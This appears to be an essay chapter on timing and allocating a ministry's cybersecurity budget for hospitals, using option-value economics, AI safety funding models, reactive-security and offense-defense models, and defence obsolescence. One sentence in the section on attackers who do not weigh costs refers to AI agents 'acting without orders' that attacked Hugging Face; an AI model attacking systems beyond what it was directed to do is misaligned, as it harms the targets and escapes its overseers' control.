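The main argument for waiting is that people will understand the threat better when it is closer. Ord called the difficulty of judging distant threats "nearsightedness" in his Global Priorities Project essay. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that a different danger mattered more, or that commercial researchers would have solved her problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

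Ord still thought that working out which direction to take, improving skills and recruiting others could be worth ten times as much early as late, because the benefits last or grow. Nearsightedness also matters less for this work, since a trained person can switch to whatever problem turns up. The ministry's equivalent would be to train engineers this year and wait to buy filters against one particular kind of attack.

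Tools may also get cheaper or better. Suppose a scanner costs $20 million now and will cost $15 million in a year. Waiting saves $5 million plus a year's interest on the $20 million, so waiting is worthwhile if the scanner would have prevented less harm than that during the year. The official can repeat the calculation every year until the saving no longer covers the harm. The forecast price may be wrong, though. Prices often fall because early customers pay for the first production lines, and they can jump in an emergency, as they did in the spring of 2020 when governments were outbidding each other for masks.

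Waiting also avoids buying defences against attacks that never come. Supporters of early spending reply that fire insurance isn't wasted just because the house never burns down. They are right that a purchase shouldn't be judged only by what happened afterwards, but the money could have paid for nurses instead. The more threats a ministry insures against, and the less likely each one is, the more it will spend on defences it never needs.

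Officials may worry too much about waste. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, notes that an event with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen, and that people then tend to think its chance was practically zero all along, so someone who prepared for it looks foolish. He thought this probably leads people to do too little about dangers that might come soon.

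### Option value

Economists have worked out how much waiting to learn can be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that might be developed, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Suppose a valley will be worth $100 million if a company builds on it. Left undeveloped, it will be worth either $200 million or $40 million, with equal chances, depending on what biologists find there, which averages $120 million. If the owner waits for the biologists' report and builds only if they find little, the valley is worth (200 + 100) / 2 = $150 million on average.

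The extra $30 million is the option value, or what it is worth to keep the decision open until more is known. Anyone who builds at once loses it, because nobody can rebuild the old valley. If D is the later value of the developed land, P is the later value of the preserved land and E means the average over everything that might happen, then:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The first term is the average result when the owner chooses after the news arrives, and the second is the result when she chooses now, based on the averages. The difference is never negative, because if the news is useless, she can still make the choice she would have made without it.

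In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to a company that can build a factory now or later. Once the company spends money it can't get back, it loses the option to wait, so it should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act afterwards.

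A defence budget can involve both kinds of loss. Suppose a scanner costs $100 million and there is an even chance that the threat is serious. If it is, the scanner prevents $300 million of harm; otherwise it prevents none. Buying now gains $50 million on average, because the expected benefit is $150 million. If the ministry will know in a year whether the threat is serious, and no harm can occur before then, it can wait and buy the scanner only if the threat is serious. Waiting then gives an even chance of a $200 million net gain, or $100 million on average. This is $50 million more than buying now, which is the option value of waiting, so the ministry should wait.

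If a serious threat would do $120 million of its damage in the first year, a scanner bought after that year would prevent only $180 million. Waiting would therefore gain half of $80 million (180 − 100), or $40 million, so the ministry should buy now. The two choices are equal when the first year's damage is $100 million. The ministry should also buy now if it could resell an unneeded scanner for the full $100 million, because it would have nothing to lose by acting early. Few defences can be resold at full price, but engineers whom the ministry can move to other work and equipment on a short lease carry almost as little risk.

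A government can't recover some of the money it spends on prevention, and it can't repair some of the harm it fails to prevent. Pindyck (1998) writes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that these two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves both out, so it makes a government too quick to spend in the first case and too slow to act in the second.

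In Pindyck's models the first effect is stronger, and more uncertainty always means more delay. Under his formula, with a discount rate of 4% and damage that has no trend but moves up or down by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the expected benefits are twice the costs. In another of his examples, a $4 billion programme would stop emissions of a pollutant that never breaks down. If the future amount of the pollutant is certain, the government should start at once. If the amount varies randomly by about 1 million tons a year, the government should wait until the amount exceeds 6.7 million tons. If it varies by 4 million tons a year, that threshold rises to 16.2 million.

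These models favour waiting because they assume that a government adopting the policy commits itself to all the future costs, while one that waits another month suffers only another month of emissions. Pindyck thinks this is often true of environmental policy, but he concedes that treating every cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. The assumption fits fast attacks badly, because one unprotected month could bring most of the loss, and a ministry can usually cancel part of a security contract. Pindyck cites earlier work by Charles Kolstad, who found that when all costs are recoverable, faster learning is a reason to cut pollution more at first, and that when some are not, uncertainty could justify either larger or smaller early cuts. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, agrees that unrecoverable spending often outweighs irreversible damage in such models, and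 re-examines the result for damage that starts at a tipping point people can still avoid.

The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the valley arrives over time whatever anyone does to the land. A ministry learns this way when attackers hit other countries. But it won't find out how its own hospitals would cope unless it pays somebody to test them, so if it only waits, it may know little more in a year than it does today.

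Officials have no standard percentage to add for option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites only a handful of estimates. For Costa Rica's forests, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over three quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up.

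### An example with warning

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a new kind of attack will reach the hospitals and do $100 million of harm. If the ministry does nothing, it should expect to lose $40 million. An early defence costs $10 million and, because nobody knows the attack's details yet, works only half the time. The expected total in millions, counting both spending and harm, is:

10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 30

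A late defence costs $20 million, since the ministry has to buy it in a hurry, but it works 90% of the time because the engineers know what they are defending against. The ministry buys it only if it gets a warning in time, and the chance of that, if the attack is coming, is w. With a warning the ministry pays 20 and still expects to lose 10. Without one it loses 100. The expected total is:

0.4 × [w × 30 + (1 − w) × 100] = 40 − 28w

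Waiting is cheaper than the early defence when 40 − 28w is below 30, or when w, the chance of a timely warning, is above about 0.36. The threshold is this low even though the late defence costs twice as much, partly because the ministry pays for the late defence in at most 40% of cases but for the early one in all of them.

The ministry can also buy the early defence and add the late one if a warning comes. If the two fail independently, both fail 5% of the time, and the expected total is 30 − 10w. At w = 0.3 this is 27, against 30 for the early defence alone and 31.6 for plain waiting. Waiting beats the combination only when w is above about 0.56, a higher threshold than for beating the early defence alone. An official who assumes the ministry must choose between early and late spending will therefore wait too often.

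She can also try to raise w, by detecting attacks sooner or preparing to build faster. Suppose a $3 million hedge, which pays for a prototype filter and a small trained team, raises w from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected total is then 3 + 40 − 28 × 0.8 = 20.6, compared with 31.6 for waiting without the hedge. The hedge would be better than any of the other plans even if it cost $9 million.

The result depends on how effective the hedge is. If the hedge raised w only to 0.5, the total would be 29, which is worse than the total for buying the early defence and adding the late one. The result depends less on the chance of an attack, which the official probably knows least about. If that chance is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the early defence costs as much as it saves, but the hedge is still worth buying. If the chance is 0.8, the ministry should buy both the hedge and the early defence.

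Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a company can install a full system now, run a small pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot. Faster technical progress can be a reason to postpone the full system and run more pilots, if a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. Tewari works for a venture capital firm and has not tested the model on real companies.

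### Models made for AI safety funders

Most formal work on when to pay for AI safety was done for charitable foundations. One common view was that a patient foundation should invest its money and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) name Michael Dickens among those who held this view. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, they set out to test it with a model that includes the arrival date of AGI.

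Ord's 2014 essay contains no equations. He relied on a survey of AI experts. Their median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040 for the whole group and 2050 for the leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years left, he recommended choosing a direction and building up people and resources over the next decade, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later.

Cotton-Barratt added a reason for starting the specific research sooner. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra researcher will make more difference. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises with the logarithm of the total effort. On that assumption, an extra $10 million does about ten times as much good when added to $100 million as when added to $1 billion.

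Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with the value of work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. His first model calculates how many times as valuable the early work is by multiplying three ratios, for which he used colleagues' median guesses. They guessed that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much total effort. In this model, work on early AI is therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

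Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase in effort now is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The result then depends on how much work people had already done, not on the size of the future effort. His colleagues put that earlier work at three times as much for late AI. Work on early AI is therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on late AI, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. His colleagues also disagreed widely, and using a different person's guesses could reverse the answer.

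Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, then about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early efforts do little, later ones do much more, and further work eventually adds little. Using their best guesses, they found that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and up to 35% if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard. They estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average rate until 2030 was about 30% a year if the median date for AGI's arrival was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050.

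They also added a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI in which the funder knows it is coming and spends much more quickly. Six months of alarm raised the value of the best plan by 36%, and a year raised it by 56%. With an alarm, the best plan was to spend more beforehand rather than save more for it, possibly because last-minute money achieves more when earlier work has already reached the steep part of the curve. Some early spending makes the warning more useful, as the hedge does in the hospital example.

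All of these models use dates that are now outdated. In 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task is 2030. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. The decade he set aside in 2014 for building up people and resources has passed, so by his original reasoning more of the money should now fund work on specific dangers. In *Broad Timelines* he urges governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but worries that AI safety specialists may already be planning too heavily around it. Some of the most useful projects, such as founding a research field, take years to produce results.

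Newer forecasts also change the models' results. If early and late AI are about equally likely and Cotton-Barratt's other inputs stay the same, work on early AI is 15 times as valuable as work on late AI in his first model and 3 times as valuable in his second, so the two models no longer disagree. The other inputs have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015. In 2022, the 2030 and 2040 dates in Cook and Corlouer's model were 8 and 18 years away. Ord's median is 12 years away, which falls between the two and would put the best rate for a problem of medium difficulty somewhere between 12% and 30% a year.

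A finance ministry can't apply these percentages directly. A foundation has a fixed endowment, so whatever it spends this year, plus the interest that money would have earned, is unavailable when a warning comes. A government can tax and borrow later. If it spends $10 million on hospital defences now, it can still raise $20 million after a warning, so it has little reason to build up savings. The foundation models therefore probably overstate the case for holding money back when a government is paying, as long as the legislature can release new money quickly. However, raising more money later won't shorten the preparation. A team that needs two years of training will still need two years, whether the government pays from savings or new debt.

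## Preventing attacks or repairing the damage quickly

The official's plans so far guard against an attack that happens at most once. Ordinary criminals attack repeatedly, and when engineers close one way in, the criminals look for another. She learns from each attack where the defences are weak, but she still has to decide how much to spend on keeping attackers out and how much on limiting the damage once they are in.

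### Moving money to where the attacks are

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that reactive spending can do nearly as well as the best advance plan if the defender learns from all past attacks. Reactive spending has a bad name because people associate it with chasing the latest flaw, and security managers often hear that they should find and strengthen weak points before anyone attacks.

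In the model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system. Spending on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use but does not block it. In each round, the defender allocates the budget, the attacker sees the allocation and picks a route, and the defender learns which route it was. The defender then gives that route more weight and rescales all the shares so they still add up to the budget.

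Suppose the ministry has $60 million to defend three routes into its hospitals: staff email, suppliers' remote access and medical devices. It starts by spending $20 million on each and multiplies a route's weight by 1.5 after every attack that uses it. After one attack through a supplier, it spends $25.7 million on suppliers' access and $17.1 million on each of the others. After a second attack through a supplier, it spends $31.8 million on suppliers' access and $14.1 million on each of the others. Barth and colleagues reduce the multiplier as attacks accumulate, so the defender doesn't overreact to any one attack.

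They prove a limit on how much this defender loses by not knowing the future. Suppose all routes are equally easy to protect, and each dollar of defence on a route adds a dollar to the attacker's cost of using it. Compared with the best fixed plan, the attacker's average profit per attack is higher by at most:

B × [√(ln N / 2T) + (ln N + 1) / T]

Here B is the defender's budget, N is the number of routes and T is the number of attacks. With ten routes, the gap is at most 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and under 4% after 1,000. The best fixed plan is a demanding comparison because choosing it requires knowing in advance how often attackers will use each route. The proof holds for any sequence of attacks, so attackers need not be rational.

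Real planners lack this foresight, and a reactive defender can do much better than them. Suppose only one of a hospital's ten departments holds anything attackers want, but the planner doesn't know which. She splits the money equally, so that department gets a tenth of it, and attackers earn ten times as much per dollar as they would if she had known. After enough attacks, a reactive defender moves most of the money there from the departments nobody attacks.

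The result holds only if money can be moved between defences without much loss. A ministry can move engineers from securing email to securing suppliers' access within a week, but it can't repurpose a filter built for one kind of medical device. The result also requires that no single attack be catastrophic. When the defender doesn't know the routes in advance, the rule allocates nothing to a route until somebody has used it, so the first attack on each route meets no defence. A hospital can learn cheaply from a first attack that costs $50,000, but if the attack destroys every patient record and the backups, the hospital has no chance to use the lesson. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive spending is ill-suited to such attacks.

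Their theorem also measures the attacker's profit, not the hospital's loss. A criminal who earns $100,000 in ransom may close an emergency department and do $10 million of harm, so a small gap in profit could mean a large gap in damage. If attackers change their methods every few months, even the best fixed plan may be poor, so matching it is less impressive. Barth and colleagues say a similar result holds against a planner who revises the plan a fixed number of times. They also advise managers to give older attacks less and less weight, which seems sensible when AI systems are changing the attacks.

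### When waiting is rational

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion about attackers who do weigh costs. In their model, the iterated weakest link, the defender knows what it would cost to defend against each of many possible attacks, but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still available, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

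When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, they correctly expected less fraud in shops but did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to cash machines abroad and to purchases where nobody has to present a card. Many banks then began giving customers card readers that check PINs for online payments.

In Böhme and Moore's example, 25 attacks threaten an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on. The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more in later rounds. Uncertainty is how widely the true costs of attacks spread around the defender's estimates.

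| Uncertainty | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, both defenders block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less. With a little uncertainty, the defender who can buy defences only once buys an extra one to be safe, while the other buys two fewer and waits to see which ones she needs. The second defender suffers more attacks, but the return on her security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the first. At high uncertainty, the first defender buys no defences because she can't tell which are worth the money. The second still buys a few and adds others as attacks reveal where she is weak.

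A hospital that suffers an occasional breach may therefore have a sensible security budget. But Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses. A ministry that also counts the harm to patients and neighbouring hospitals should wait for fewer attacks before strengthening defences than a single hospital would.

If uncertainty is moderate, the defender should also buy more at the start when defences need a large initial investment that she can't recover. Models of option value usually give the opposite result.

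The defender can also pay to reduce her uncertainty about the flaws in a system. *The Days Before Zero Day*, a 2016 extension of the model, adds a developer's spending on secure design, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive. In Böhme and Moore's example, reducing uncertainty from 4 to 1 cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1% for a defender who can add defences later. This would be a reason for the ministry to pay for tests of its hospital systems before buying many filters.

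### Finding flaws or ending breaches

Repair can mean fixing a flaw or getting an intruder out. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats these as separate expenses. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Here the defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on ending breaches, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

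The two sides race to find a flaw. The defender finds and fixes it at a rate m, the discovery rate. If m is 1 a month, this takes a month on average, and if m is 4, it takes about a week. If the attacker wins the race, the breach lasts until the defender ends it, which happens at a rate u, the repair rate. The attacker gains v for every month inside, and pays c for each unit of search effort, which finds flaws at a rate r. The attacker stays away when:

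m × u ≥ v × r / c

An attacker's first small unit of effort has a chance of about r/m of winning the race, and a win is worth v/u on average. The attack isn't worthwhile if the product of the two is at most c, so deterrence requires the discovery rate m times the repair rate u to reach a threshold of rv/c. Faster repair can therefore make up for slower discovery, and vice versa. If the threshold is 4, a discovery rate of 4 with a repair rate of 1 deters the attacker, and so do rates of 2 and 2. Below the threshold, the chance of a breach is 1 − √(m × u / threshold).

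Suppose a breach costs $100 million a month and lasts a month on average, so that u is 1 and the expected loss per breach is $100 million. The ministry starts with a discovery rate of 1 and needs a rate of 4 to deter attackers. If raising the rate by one costs k, the total expected cost in millions is:

k × (m − 1) + 100 × (1 − √(m / 4))

If the ministry buys nothing, the chance of a breach is 0.5 and the expected loss is $50 million. Near the starting rate, extra discovery prevents harm worth $25 million per unit. Just before full deterrence, it prevents only $12.5 million per unit. The best budget depends on where k falls relative to these two values:

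- At a unit cost of $30 million, the ministry should buy nothing, since even the first increase costs more than it saves.
- At $20 million, it should raise the rate to about 1.56. This costs $11.25 million and lowers the chance of a breach to 0.375, so the total is $48.75 million. Full deterrence would cost $60 million.
- At $10 million, it should buy full deterrence for $30 million.

At the middle price, the ministry saves $1.25 million compared with doing nothing, which is much less than the likely error in its estimates.

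When attackers improve, the ministry should sometimes spend less on defence. If AI makes the attackers' search twice as productive, the ministry needs a discovery rate of 8 to deter them. At a unit cost of $20 million, it should buy nothing, even though the chance of a breach is 65%. At $10 million, it should stop at a rate of about 3.1, spend $21 million instead of $30 million, and accept a 37.5% chance of a breach. But AI may also help the ministry's engineers. If it halves the unit cost from $10 million to $5 million, the ministry should again buy full deterrence, for $35 million.

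The ministry could also pay for faster repair, not just for discovery. At the starting point, raising the repair rate is worth $75 million per unit, three times as much as raising the discovery rate, because faster repair makes attacks less profitable and also shortens every breach. If both cost $20 million per unit, the ministry should spend about $16 million on repair and nothing on extra discovery. Breaches would then last about 16 days instead of a month, and the chance of a breach would fall to about 33%. The total expected cost would be about $34 million, compared with $48.75 million with discovery alone.

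The number of breaches can be a poor measure of such spending because it can miss the benefit of repair. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender who funds both discovery and repair has a 58% chance of a breach, the same as one who can fund only discovery. But the first defender's expected time under attack is less than half as long.

Fast repair reduces harm only when the damage grows with time. A closed emergency department does more harm each day it stays closed, and an attacker who demands a ransom has less leverage over a hospital that can restore its own systems. But an attacker who wants patient records may copy them all in the first hour. In that case, removing him after two weeks instead of four reduces neither the hospital's loss nor his gain, and the ministry should fund discovery instead.

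### Attackers who do not weigh costs

Majumdar and Chavan call their numbers illustrative and do not fit them to data about real attacks. They checked their formulas on 300 random settings and simulated some of the results, which confirms the mathematics but not that attackers behave as assumed.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker sees the defences, works out the expected profit and attacks only if there is one. Criminals who rent their tools and want to make money may behave roughly like this. A foreign intelligence service may want one hospital's records for reasons whose value no outsider could estimate. AI agents acting without orders, like those that attacked Hugging Face, may not make this calculation at all.

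If the attacker in the hospital example keeps searching at the starting level whatever the ministry does, a discovery rate of 4 leaves a 20% chance of a breach instead of zero. At a unit cost of $10 million, reaching that rate costs $30 million and reduces the expected loss from $50 million to $20 million, so the ministry only breaks even. It should stop at a rate of about 2.2, where spending plus expected loss is about $43 million. If the attacker is equally likely to be deterrable or determined, the best rate is about 3.1. Spending on discovery still helps against a determined attacker, but the last part of the budget was meant for deterrence and loses most of its value.

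Even attackers who weigh costs may respond to better defences by attacking more often. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment to an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt costs $10,000 and success is worth $1 million, the attacker gives up only when an attempt has less than about a 1% chance of working. If the hospital lowers that chance from 10% to 2.7%, the attacker's most profitable number of attempts rises from about 22 to 37. The chance that at least one succeeds still falls from 91% to 63%, but the hospital's staff have more attacks to deal with.

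The threshold depends on the attacker's costs. If AI lowers the price of an attempt to $1,000, the hospital has to reduce the chance of success to about 0.1% to deter the same attacker. Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending against such an attacker is generally well above what the Gordon-Loeb model recommends. The best amount can also change abruptly after a small change in the system's initial vulnerability. An official near one of these jumps should be wary of settling on half the money, because half may buy a defence that deters nobody.

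Deterrence is harder still when the attacker can choose among many targets. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) models an attacker who can hit one facility at a time and sees how well each is protected. To deter this attacker completely, the defender has to give every facility worth attacking some minimum level of protection.

Suppose an attack costs $2 million and would do $10 million of harm at any of 40 hospitals, and the attacker values that harm as much as the ministry does. He will hold back only if at least 80% of attacks on every hospital would fail. If the ministry protects 39 hospitals and leaves one open, he will attack that one. The ministry therefore has to pay for the equivalent of 32 fully protected hospitals (40 × 0.8) to prevent one $10 million loss, which is worthwhile only if full protection costs less than about $310,000 a hospital. Prevention is easier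 to justify when one defence can cover all 40, such as a fix to software they share, or when an attacker could hit many at once and do far more than $10 million of harm.

### When both sides spend more

If the ministry increases its budget, attackers may increase theirs, and AI can act like a larger budget for both. Arguments about missile defence often use the cost ratio, which is the amount the defender must pay to cancel one more dollar of the attacker's spending. This ratio may change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both models, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high enough.

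In software, more searching for flaws by both attackers and defenders could at first give attackers more openings and later leave them with fewer. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the two sides search for them separately. If each side spends enough to find 10, the defenders will have fixed about one of the 10 that the attackers know, which leaves 9 they can use. If each side finds 50, the attackers can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds 99, it falls to about one.

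A single usable flaw may be enough for a breach, so the defenders in this example are not safe until they have found nearly every flaw and fixed what they found without adding new ones. Majumdar and Chavan prove that continued testing and repair will eventually cover every attack on a system if the number of possible attacks is finite, each one stays discoverable and no repair is later undone. If the number keeps growing, each attack may still be covered eventually, but at any time there can be others that are not. Software that gains new abilities every few months is closer to the second case, and each new version may put the defenders back near the start.

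Even when growth favours defence, both sides still have to pay for that growth. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states choosing how much to arm, finds that they are best off when defence has a large advantage, because small forces then deter attack. They are worst off when the attacker's advantage is in the middle of the range, because deterrence requires large forces and any war is also large. Although the paper models war, a ministry protecting hospitals from criminals could face a similar middle range, in which it pays for expensive defences and still suffers serious breaches.

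The same increase in spending may therefore help some systems more than others. Banks, power companies and foreign governments look for flaws in the operating systems that hospitals use, so defenders may together already be doing enough that more searching would favour them over attackers. A booking system that only this country's hospitals use gets far less attention from defenders, while AI makes it easier for attackers to examine. A little more testing may not be enough for defenders to catch up, and the official should compare its cost with that of moving the hospitals to a widely used product.

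## Allowing for defences that suddenly stop working

A widely used product also has a disadvantage, because a serious flaw in it puts every hospital that uses it at risk on the same day. Some defences lose their value slowly and others all at once, and this difference affects the budget. So far the ministry has mostly planned as if defences keep working once installed.

A defence can wear out gradually, as when staff forget their training or a filter catches a slightly smaller share of attacks each month. It can also become obsolete suddenly, losing most of its value in one step because the technology it guards against has changed. This happened to coastal forts, battleships and SAGE, an American computer network for directing fighters against bombers.

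Suppose the ministry owns defences worth $100 million. If they lose 20% of their value each year, the ministry loses $20 million of protection in the first year and can budget about that much for upkeep. If they instead have a 20% chance each year of becoming worthless, the average loss is also $20 million, but the actual loss is either nothing or $100 million. An upkeep budget of $20 million would be too large in most years and $80 million short in a year when they fail. Owning ten unrelated defences worth $10 million each would make the losses steadier, unless all ten depend on the same software.

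### The value of a defence that may not last

If a defence prevents b of harm a year, the discount rate is r and the yearly chance of obsolescence is h, the defence is worth:

b / (r + h)

A dollar of benefit in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, and the chance that the defence is still working then is e^(−ht). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years gives the formula b / (r + h). Gradual wear at a rate d enters in the same way, giving b / (r + d + h). Because the formula treats wear and sudden failure alike, it gives the average value but doesn't show how unevenly the losses arrive.

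Suppose a filter prevents $20 million of harm a year and the discount rate is 3%. If the threat changes slowly and h, the annual chance that the filter stops working, is 2%, the filter is worth $20 million / (0.03 + 0.02) = $400 million. If h is 22%, the filter lasts four and a half years on average and is worth $20 million / (0.03 + 0.22) = $80 million.

Building time reduces these values further. If the filter takes four years to build, the ministry gets the benefit later, and a breakthrough may defeat the design before anybody installs it. Multiplying each value by e^(−4(r + h)) gives about $327 million at h = 2% and $29 million at h = 22%. In the fast-changing case, the design has only a 41% chance of lasting until the filter is ready. A filter built in one year would be worth $62 million in that case, more than twice as much as one that took four.

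Nobody can measure h in advance, but the official can work out what value would change her decision. If the filter costs $60 million and takes four years to build, it pays for itself only if h is below about 14%, which means it lasts at least seven years on average. She can then ask her engineers whether they expect a filter to last that long against AI systems that improve every few months.

### When the defence fails just as the attack comes

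The formula still overstates the value of many defences because it treats obsolescence and attacks as unrelated. Often the attacker causes the obsolescence and then chooses when to exploit it. Suppose $5 million of the filter's yearly benefit comes from stopping routine attacks. The other $15 million comes from stopping a major attack that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would do $300 million of harm. If attackers would launch the major attack only after finding a way round the filter, the filter never stops it. At h = 22%, the filter is then worth $5 million / 0.25 = $20 million instead of $80 million.

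The ministry may not know that the filter has failed, since an attacker who can get round it has no reason to say so. German forces, for example, kept using the Enigma cipher for years while Allied codebreakers read their messages.

A hospital that trusts its filter may also stop keeping paper records or practising for an outage. If this adds K to the damage when the filter fails, the filter is worth:

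(b − h × K) / (r + h)

With K at $100 million and the full $20 million yearly benefit, the filter's value is $360 million at h = 2% but −$8 million at h = 22%. In the second case, the hospitals would be better off without the filter unless the ministry makes them keep the paper records.

### Adjusting the spending as defences wear out

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds gradual wear to the model behind the 37% ceiling. The modelled organisation can change its spending at any time during a year, and its protection wears away at a rate of 20%. Attacks come in bursts because each one makes another more likely for the next few weeks. The organisation faces about 60 attacks a year. Without further spending, 65% of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The best spending plan cuts the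 expected loss from about $395,000 to $142,000.

The best adjustable plan produced a net benefit 15% higher than the best constant rate of spending when the organisation started with almost no protection, and 2.6% higher when it started with a lot. Very little of this gain seems to come from reacting to attacks. Callegaro and colleagues also compared the adjustable plan with a schedule fixed in advance. When the schedule was based on the correct average number of attacks, reacting added at most 0.6% for an organisation starting from nothing. When the schedule assumed fewer than half the true number, reacting added 8% to 11%. An official would therefore do better to find out how often her hospitals face attacks before working out how to respond to each burst.

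Some of the advantage over constant spending may also come from the one-year limit. Protection bought in December has little time to prevent harm before the year ends, so the best plan spends less towards the end. But a ministry will still have hospitals to protect in January.

In this model, the faster protection wears away, the less the organisation should spend, because each purchase does less good. The model leaves out defences that suddenly stop working. It also makes rapid spending expensive, so the organisation would rebuild slowly after a sudden loss, even though a hospital would need the work done fast.

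### Remedies and what they cost

Suppose again that a filter costs $60 million and that h is 22%. Buying a new filter after each failure would cost about $13 million a year on average. The ministry has several ways to reduce that cost or the damage from a failure.

| Remedy | Cost in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts | $10 million for each new part | Useless if the change defeats the rest of the filter |
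| Two unlike filters | $60 million for the second | One discovery may defeat both |
| General staff and a test site | $6 million a year | No protection until there is something to install |
| Prototype of the next filter | $5 million | Factories may be slow to make copies |
| Replacement every three years | $20 million a year | Throws away filters that still work |

Replaceable parts would lower the average cost from $13 million a year to about $2 million, plus whatever the more flexible design adds to the initial price. This saving depends on engineers correctly guessing which part will become obsolete. If the detection software can be replaced but new attacks are too fast for the hardware, the ministry still needs a new filter.

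Two different filters are most valuable when their failures are unrelated. If each has a 20% chance of becoming obsolete in a year, both will become obsolete in the same year only 4% of the time. But if a single discovery defeats both in 5% of years, the chance of losing both in a year rises to about 7%, and adding a third filter with the same weakness can't bring it below 5%. The ministry should therefore ask whether the products share code or suppliers before it pays for both.

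Engineers and test sites keep most of their value when the threat changes. The $6 million pays for twenty engineers, and the ministry has to spend it even in quiet years. The engineers will look idle then to anyone searching for savings, and some may leave for better pay before the ministry needs them.

A prototype limits the loss to $5 million if the next breakthrough defeats it too. By the earlier calculation, a prototype that cuts the building time from four years to one adds $33 million to the value of a filter that the ministry later orders. Until then, the hospitals have only their old protection.

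Scheduled early replacement doesn't reduce the risk if h, the yearly risk of failure, stays the same throughout a filter's life, because a new copy is as likely to fail next year as the old one. It helps only if the replacement has a different design and the risk rises with age, perhaps because attackers have had longer to study the filter. It costs much less when the old equipment was due for replacement anyway.

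For the hospitals, replaceable parts and a small team make a sensible pair, since somebody has to build and test the new part.

### Encryption and the quantum computer

Quantum computers could suddenly make obsolete most of the encryption that protects websites, software updates and medical records in transit. They work with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and can solve a few mathematical problems in far fewer steps than ordinary computers. Two of these problems are the basis of today's public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. In RSA, a common version, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use this number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them quickly enough to be useful.

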